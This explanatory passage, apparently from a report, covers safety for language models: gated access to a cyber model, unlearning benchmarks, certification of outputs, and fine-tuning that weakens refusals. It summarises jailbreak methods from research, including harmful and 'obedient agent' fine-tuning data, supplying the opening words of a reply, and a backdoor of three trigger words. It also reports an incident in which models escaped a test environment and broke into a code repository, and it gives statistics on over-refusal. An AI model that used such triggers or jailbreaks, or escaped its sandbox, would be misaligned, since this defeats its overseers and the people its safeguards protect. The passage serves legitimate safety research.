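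The latest addition is OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, announced on 5 November 2026, which finds exploitable software flaws and develops fixes. Riley (2026) calls it an Astra model in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reports, it is available first to a limited number of customers in the Daybreak Red tier. OpenAI has added identity checks, account security requirements and extra monitoring.

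The model found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox. CyberScoop reported that it also developed exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, while TechCrunch described the same work as preparing patches for 948 potential issues. Deleting the knowledge needed to write the exploits would probably also remove much of the model's ability to find and test the patches.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue, the tier for defenders, put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The complaint is stronger for tasks that open-weight models already do well. Restricting those tasks mostly burdens defenders, but restricting capabilities that only the newest closed models have can still delay attackers.

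Approving the user also doesn't control what an AI agent does once it starts work. During the summer, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into part of an online code repository. OpenAI therefore used a simulation of that incident to train GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope the researcher sets.

Anthropic has taken a similar approach by releasing one model under two levels of safeguards, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

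### Pairs of harmful and harmless questions

Developers would have less need for gating if they could remove the harmful uses of a subject and keep the rest. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) tests how close current methods come to this. Its benchmark has 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless texts covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity and disinformation. One pair matches a request for a script to steal users' data with a question about how to protect it.

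Kale and Harris fine-tuned models on both kinds of text, then applied unlearning to the harmful kind. An AI judge scored the replies to harmless queries for helpfulness and the replies to harmful ones for harmfulness, both from 0 to 1. The separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
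|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on both kinds of text | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| After gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| After SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| After RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless text and refusals | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless text only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

RMU achieved half as much separation as the model that never saw the harmful text. Its separation increased with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.26 at 3 billion parameters to 0.53 at 32 billion. Which concepts a model separated well depended more on the model than on the method. For example, automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three methods on the smallest Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama.

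The benchmark is easier than the vaccine example because the purpose of most of its harmful queries is obvious. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 the harmless ones, so a model might also tell them apart by style. Kale and Harris excluded subjects such as bioterrorism. Their test queries also come from the training texts. A high separation score would therefore be weak evidence that a method can separate dangerous from useful virology.

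### Protecting the harmless directions

Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, tries to prevent damage to harmless uses by restricting how the weights can change. The method, OBU, first runs harmless queries through the model and records the activations entering certain layers. It finds the few directions that account for 95% of the activations' total squared size, and lets unlearning act only on what lies outside them. If the columns of V are the protected directions, h is an activation and ΔW is the change that unlearning makes to the weights W, the layer's new output is:

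new output = W h + ΔW (h − V Vᵀ h)

With two activations and the first direction protected, a harmless query might produce (3, 0). The part in brackets is then (0, 0), and unlearning changes nothing. A harmful query that produces (3, 1) leaves (0, 1), so unlearning can act on the second number. But if the harmful query also produced (3, 0), unlearning couldn't affect it. The method therefore works only when harmful and harmless queries produce different activations, so it can't separate two people who ask the same question.

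Ronchetti tested OBU on four small models, using held-out ConceptGuard queries to measure how often each model complied with harmful requests. The table gives these rates as percentages, before and after applying the version of OBU that trains a small set of added weights.

| Model | Complied with harmful queries | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5 → 3.9 | 49.3 → 48.0 | 73.9 → 72.9 |
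| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6 → 23.3 | 41.1 → 40.6 | 57.1 → 56.3 |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0 → 66.9 | 38.4 → 28.1 | 52.4 → 32.3 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8 → 99.6 | 42.7 → 42.1 | 58.0 → 58.2 |

OBU made Qwen refuse far more harmful requests but barely reduced what it knew. OBU had no useful effect on SmolLM3, which hardly ever refused before the treatment. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and it also lost 20 points of general knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that OBU mostly steers a model towards refusals it could already produce, which makes it a form of suppression.

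The paper also reports that OBU preserved nearly 100% accuracy on harmless queries, but this measure counts any reply that isn't a refusal as accurate, even if it is wrong. Granite scored 99.8% on this measure despite the damage to its general knowledge.

There is little evidence that OBU resists attacks. Placing one harmless question and answer before a harmful request raised Qwen's compliance after OBU from 1.5% to 15.8%. A control without the protected directions complied with none of these requests, although Ronchetti attributes this to damage that stopped it from processing the harmless example properly. In a fine-tuning test, the OBU model didn't regain its lost accuracy within 100 steps, but it had only about one percentage point to regain. Ronchetti didn't compare OBU with RMU or NPO.

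### Certifying what the model outputs

These methods leave knowledge in the weights, so they fail the usual standard of matching a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. Alkhatib and colleagues propose judging them by their outputs instead, building on conformal prediction, which turns a model's single guess into a set of possible answers with a known error rate.

A developer who wants the set to contain the right answer at least 95% of the time takes, say, 99 labelled examples that the model didn't train on. The developer scores each example by how unlikely its right answer was according to the model, ranks the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 95th as the cut-off. For a new input, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the cut-off. If the new input comes from the same source as the 99 examples, the guarantee holds however good or bad the model is, though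 a bad model produces longer sets.

For unlearning, Alkhatib and colleagues want the set to keep the right answer for retained data and to leave it out for forgotten data. More generally, the developer chooses a test of whether an output is acceptable, such as whether it reveals private information, and two numbers, α and β. The model must satisfy:

P(acceptable output on retained data) ≥ 1 − α

P(unacceptable output on forgotten data) ≥ β

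"Acceptable" in the second line means the output would pass the test for retained data, so a model that does not give the forgotten answer is doing what the developer wants.

A retrained reference model can fail this standard. On ImageNet, retraining reduced accuracy on the forgotten images from 84% to 33%, but the prediction sets still contained the right label almost as often as before. This is limited evidence of remaining knowledge, because a less certain model can still include the right label by adding more labels to each set.

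Token Inoculation could pass certification. If the test is whether the model answers a question instead of refusing, Qwen2.5-14B without the marker would meet the second condition with β a little below 0.86 for questions like WMDP's. The model also refused about 25% of ordinary virology questions, so α for that subject would have to be about 0.25. Customers could learn from the certificate how the hosted service behaves, but the certificate would be void as soon as someone inserted the marker.

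The main objection is that such a guarantee describes an average, while attackers choose questions likely to extract the secret. Even if a model leaks a secret in only 1% of replies, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of getting it. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can also reuse it.

Alkhatib and colleagues accept that adversarial probing can break the assumption that new inputs resemble the calibration examples, and point to versions of conformal prediction that tolerate changes in the inputs. These versions generally need a limit on how far the inputs can shift, and an attacker has no reason to stay within it. Alkhatib and colleagues also want separate research on stopping attackers from recovering training data from the weights. A developer should therefore publish an output guarantee alongside the results of attacks, and state which prompts, users and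 software settings the guarantee covers.

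## Fine-tuning: updates that remove unwanted behaviour or safety training

Access gating works only if the model refuses unapproved users, and an ordinary update can weaken those refusals. A model learns to refuse harmful requests late in training, and later fine-tuning can unintentionally undo some of that learning. This often happens after the developer has finished its safety tests, because the person making the update is a customer of a fine-tuning service or someone who downloaded an open-weight model.

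### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave both models 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table shows the percentage of replies that scored 5.

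| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of an "absolutely obedient agent" | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca (everyday instructions and answers) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (a similar collection) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20. They also tested "obedient agent" examples, which contained nothing toxic. These gave the model a new name and had it reply with an eager opening sentence before carrying out a harmless request, such as writing something funny about cats. None of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged these examples.

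Alpaca and Dolly did less damage, but they are the kind of data an ordinary customer might use. Qi and colleagues warned that attackers could search for the harmless data that weakens safety the most. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites later work in which about 100 harmless examples did severe damage. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of jailbreaks from single digits to as much as 87.12%.

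### Newer models and better measurements

Two experiments at the National Research Council Canada reached different conclusions about fine-tuning on harmless data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on 14,624 examples each from Alpaca and Dolly. In every case, the models fulfilled substantially more harmful requests after training. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. Two versions of Llama trained with the same data and settings but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests.

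In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models on Alpaca and on specific tasks, such as school mathematics. Safety usually worsened during the first or second pass through the data and then improved. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful replies fell from 27.0% to 8.5%.

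The experiments also measured different things. Fraser and colleagues counted fulfilled requests, whereas Vishnubhotla and colleagues mainly counted replies that another model, Llama Guard, classified as harmful. A reply that discusses a dangerous request without giving usable help could count as fulfilling it but not as harmful.

After Qwen3-4B learned to answer science questions with a single letter, it answered many harmful requests that way too. Llama Guard also wrongly labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, and the model's measured rate of harmful replies rose to 48.7%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the coherence of replies alongside their safety.

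These results make it less certain that harmless fine-tuning is dangerous, but deliberate attacks still work on newer models. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates of 72% to 79% after harmful fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B, and a similar collapse in safety in a 14-billion-parameter version.

OpenAI is closing the kind of service that Qi and colleagues used. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, new customers lost access to self-serve fine-tuning in May 2026, and the last active customers can't start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. The closure removes one route for attackers, but people can still fine-tune open-weight models, and OpenAI must still update its own models.

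### Why a small update can weaken refusals

Refusal may depend on a small part of a model's internal activity. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Arditi and others in which a single direction in a model's activations controlled refusals on many subjects. Suppose a model refuses when its activation along that direction is above 1.0, and a request for malware produces 1.2 while a request for a bomb recipe produces 1.6. If an update lowers both values by 0.3, the model still refuses the bomb request but now writes the malware. Such differences in activation could explain why Qi and colleagues found that some categories, including malware and fraud, lost more protection than others.

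Refusal may also depend heavily on the first few words of a reply. A model will probably continue as it began, whether with "I can't help" or "Here's how". In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received only harmless fine-tuning. It gave harmful answers to 25% of harmful questions asked on their own, and to 87% when the researchers also supplied the opening words of the reply. The "obedient agent" examples could have worked similarly, by teaching the model to open with an enthusiastic promise to help.

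A third explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old abilities while learning new ones. Fine-tuning reduces the model's error only on the new examples. If these contain no harmful requests, the error doesn't increase when the model stops refusing such requests. Training can therefore change the weights that produce refusals if that helps with the new task.

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning process itself caused the damage. They replaced the Alpaca and Dolly answers with answers that Llama had written, then trained Llama on those. This did far less damage, so the new content or format in the original answers was probably the main cause. The result doesn't show which of the three mechanisms was at work, because a model needs to change very little to reproduce its own answers. The mechanisms could also operate together.

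### Removing harmful answers

Developers can use the same sensitivity to remove unwanted behaviour. Zhang, Yang and colleagues paired each of 100 harmful questions with a harmful answer and a refusal. They added 1,000 ordinary conversations to preserve the model's general abilities, and used no jailbreak prompts. Their method, Safe Unlearning, uses NPO to unlearn the harmful answers while training the model on the refusals and conversations.

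They tested the models on 100 other harmful questions. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B as percentages. The last row comes from a separate test with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous.

| Test | No defence | Refusal training | Circuit breaking | Safe Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to plain questions | 25.0 | 17.0 | 0 | 0 |
| With hand-written jailbreaks | 67.8 | 54.3 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
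| With prompts that an attack program keeps rewriting (PAIR) | 80.0 | 69.0 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| With the opening words supplied | 87.0 | 88.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless questions refused | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | 29.6 |

Unlearning 100 harmful answers also reduced harmful answers to questions the model hadn't seen in training. Zhang, Yang and colleagues call this a ripple effect. They attribute it to harmful answers having similar activations and sharing steps such as using a false ID. Refusal training teaches a model to recognise harmful questions, which a jailbreak can disguise. Unlearning instead makes the harmful answer unlikely, however the attacker phrases the request.

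After Safe Unlearning, Llama refused almost 30% of the harmless questions, while Mistral-7B refused 7.2%, up from 2.8%. On Llama, circuit breaking gave similar protection with far fewer unnecessary refusals. The harmless fine-tuning may have made the "no defence" models easier to attack than the originals.

The result is better described as removing a behaviour than as removing harmful knowledge, the description Zhang, Yang and colleagues use. After unlearning how to contaminate a city's water, Llama could still explain how a water supply works. It gave useful answers to 97 of 100 harmless questions related to the unlearned material, so much of the underlying knowledge remained. The main tests used prompts and supplied openings, so they do not show whether fine-tuning would bring the harmful answers back.

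The ripple effect was also weaker for harms without a typical set of steps. The model could still produce biased judgements or articles denying historical atrocities, because such text can be written in many different ways.

### When one refusal takes others with it

Some developers want a model to refuse less. A security company, for example, may need help testing its own systems for weaknesses. Mushtaq and colleagues collected a model's refusals on one subject, used NPO to make the model unlearn them, and then measured how often it still refused requests in seven areas.

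When Mushtaq and colleagues removed cybersecurity refusals from Mistral-7B, its refusal rate fell from 67% to 6% on cybersecurity and from 94% to 64% in a category they call "safety", while the other areas changed little. Removing the safety refusals had much wider effects. To limit these, they added a retain set of ordinary instructions and refusals from the other areas. They also tried fine-tuning on compliant answers from another model, with the same kind of retain set.

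| Mistral-7B | Before | After unlearning | Unlearning with retain set | Fine-tuning with retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals (the target) | 94.0 | 36.6 | 40.9 | 27.7 |
| Cybersecurity refusals | 67.0 | 10.0 | 69.5 | 99.0 |
| Bias refusals | 96.5 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 96.0 |
| Medical and legal refusals | 45.8 | 16.7 | 26.0 | 53.1 |
| Privacy refusals | 28.0 | 9.5 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| MMLU score | 59.1 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 56.1 |

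Unlearning lowered the MMLU score by only about a point, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the lost refusals. Using a retain set restored the cybersecurity refusals but recovered less than a third of the loss on bias. When both methods used a retain set, fine-tuning left Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B with more cybersecurity refusals than unlearning did. But fine-tuning lowered Qwen's MMLU score from 71.7% to 63.0%, while unlearning lowered it to 70.2%.

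Mushtaq and colleagues suggest that refusals spread between subjects that a model represents in similar ways. In an early layer of Mistral, the direction for cybersecurity overlapped mostly with the one for safety, which overlapped with those for every other subject. These overlaps match the damage, but two removals are too few to establish a reliable way of predicting it.

The paper calls the effect emergent misalignment, a term from earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. That term is too strong here, since refusing less often isn't the same as becoming malicious. Some of the lost refusals were also unhelpful. Qwen refused 51.5% of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions before the safety refusals were removed, and 10.5% afterwards.

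Triantafillou and colleagues point out that a partial set of examples doesn't uniquely define a behaviour. Several hundred refused requests could illustrate "refusing requests on this subject" or "refusing anything harmful", and the training loss doesn't encode which one the developer wants to remove. Zhang, Yang and colleagues benefited from the broader reading, while the security company would need the narrower one. A retain set can help by showing the model which refusals to keep.

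### One removal after another

Deletion requests keep arriving, so small losses can accumulate. Suppose a company lets each new version score up to 3% lower than the one before. After ten updates, the score could be down by 26%, since 0.97¹⁰ is about 0.74, even though every version passed its test. The small MMLU losses reported by Mushtaq and colleagues and by Zhang, Yang and colleagues came from single rounds of unlearning, so they don't show how a model would do after ten.

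The company can prevent this gradual decline by comparing every version with the same early version and retraining once the total decline reaches a limit, as Guo and colleagues do for certified removal. Processing requests in batches also reduces the number of updates.

Alternatively, the company could return to the original model each time and remove everything on the deletion list at once. This avoids repeatedly editing a damaged model, but the forget set keeps growing. The company must also keep the original weights and the deleted records, both of which it would rather destroy.

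### What the defences preserve and cost

The simplest defence is to replay safety data by mixing harmful requests and refusals into each update. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, adding 500 safety examples reduced the rate of the most harmful replies from 31.8% to 19.7%, still far above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning. Adding 1,000 gave 22.1%, so more data didn't help. Replay worked better when the model was fine-tuned on ten "obedient agent" examples, where adding ten safety examples reduced the rate from 87.3% to 13.0%. A fine-tuning service can add such data to every customer's job, but nobody can make the user of an open-weight model include it.

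A developer can also restrict how the weights change. SafeLoRA subtracts a model's weights before safety training from its weights after it to find the directions in which safety training moved them. If an update points too far away from those directions, SafeLoRA keeps only the part that lies along them. In a layer with two weights, where safety training changed only the first, an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0), losing a change to the second weight that may have been useful for the new task.

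Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that SafeLoRA reduced accuracy by varying amounts. After training on mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B solved 68.5% of the problems and gave harmful replies to 6.9% of the safety questions. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmful replies to 2.5% but solved only 49.7% of the problems. The most accurate SafeLoRA version was a much better compromise, solving 67.8% of the problems with 3.2% harmful replies. With Qwen3-8B trained on science questions, however, the version chosen for safety lowered accuracy from 77.7% to 67.8% and raised harmful replies from 5.7% to 6.6%.

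*RefusalGuard* describes a related defence that preserves the pattern of activations behind a model's refusals. The paper reports better protection than two earlier methods, but a developer would have to check that this holds for its own model and task.

Repairing a model after harmful fine-tuning can leave some of the unwanted behaviour in place. In an example from *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data reduced a reply's misalignment score from 95 to 55. The reply no longer described an imaginary skydiving scene, but it still stereotyped the people in the picture.

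Retesting lets a developer reject a bad update whatever caused the damage, but it doesn't protect anything by itself and can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three chosen words followed them. The rate of the most harmful replies was 4.2% without the words, which would look acceptable in an ordinary test, and 63.3% with them. So a provider also needs to know who supplied the training data.

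### Checking one update before release

Suppose the retailer from the earlier example wants to fine-tune its customer-service model on recent tickets about refunds. It has already removed 50 customers' phone numbers from the model. EN 304 223 only recommends security tests after a major update, but the retailer decides to test every version. The figures below are invented.

| Test | Early reference version | Current version | Candidate | Limit |
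|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund questions answered correctly | 78% | 81% | 90% | At least 81% |
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 4% | 5% | 13% | At most 6% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% | 7% | 3% | At most 8% |
| Incoherent replies | 0% | 0% | 0% | At most 1% |
| Removed phone numbers recovered | 19 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The candidate answers refund questions much better and refuses fewer harmless requests, so if the retailer had tested only usefulness, it would have released the candidate. But the candidate also fulfils more harmful requests and has revealed three of the removed numbers.

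The retailer first searches the new tickets for those numbers. If a customer wrote again and included her number, the model may have relearned it during the update, and the retailer should delete it from the data and repeat the update from the current version. If the numbers aren't in the new tickets, the earlier removal probably only suppressed them. The retailer then needs to remove them more thoroughly or retrain the model before releasing the update.

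To restore the refusals, the retailer adds safety examples and trains again. It shouldn't keep trying new random seeds until a version passes, because some will score well by luck. With 440 harmful requests and a true rate of 5%, chance can move the result by about two percentage points in either direction. The retailer should choose between versions with one set of requests and confirm the choice with another.

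Which tests matter most depends on the method used for the earlier removal. In *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 methods for removing hazardous knowledge. Methods like NPO held up better against retraining on some of the forgotten material, while methods like RMU held up better against training on an unrelated task. The refund update is closer to the unrelated task, but an attacker would train on the forgotten material. RMU's advantage may not be dependable, since training on ten harmless examples undid most of its effect in tests by Łucki and colleagues.

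Fan and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can hide a model's inability to write sensible answers about a forgotten subject. The retailer should therefore read some of the candidate's written replies to questions near the removed material, such as how to change the phone number on an account.

Checking for removed phone numbers creates another retention problem, because the retailer must keep some record of them to compare with the model's replies. It can store a keyed hash of each number, which is a code computed from the number and a secret key, and compare it with keyed hashes of any numbers the model produces. An ordinary hash would offer little protection, because a thief could hash every possible phone number and look for matches. The retailer should store the key separately from the hashes and destroy both when it retires the model and every copy it controls.
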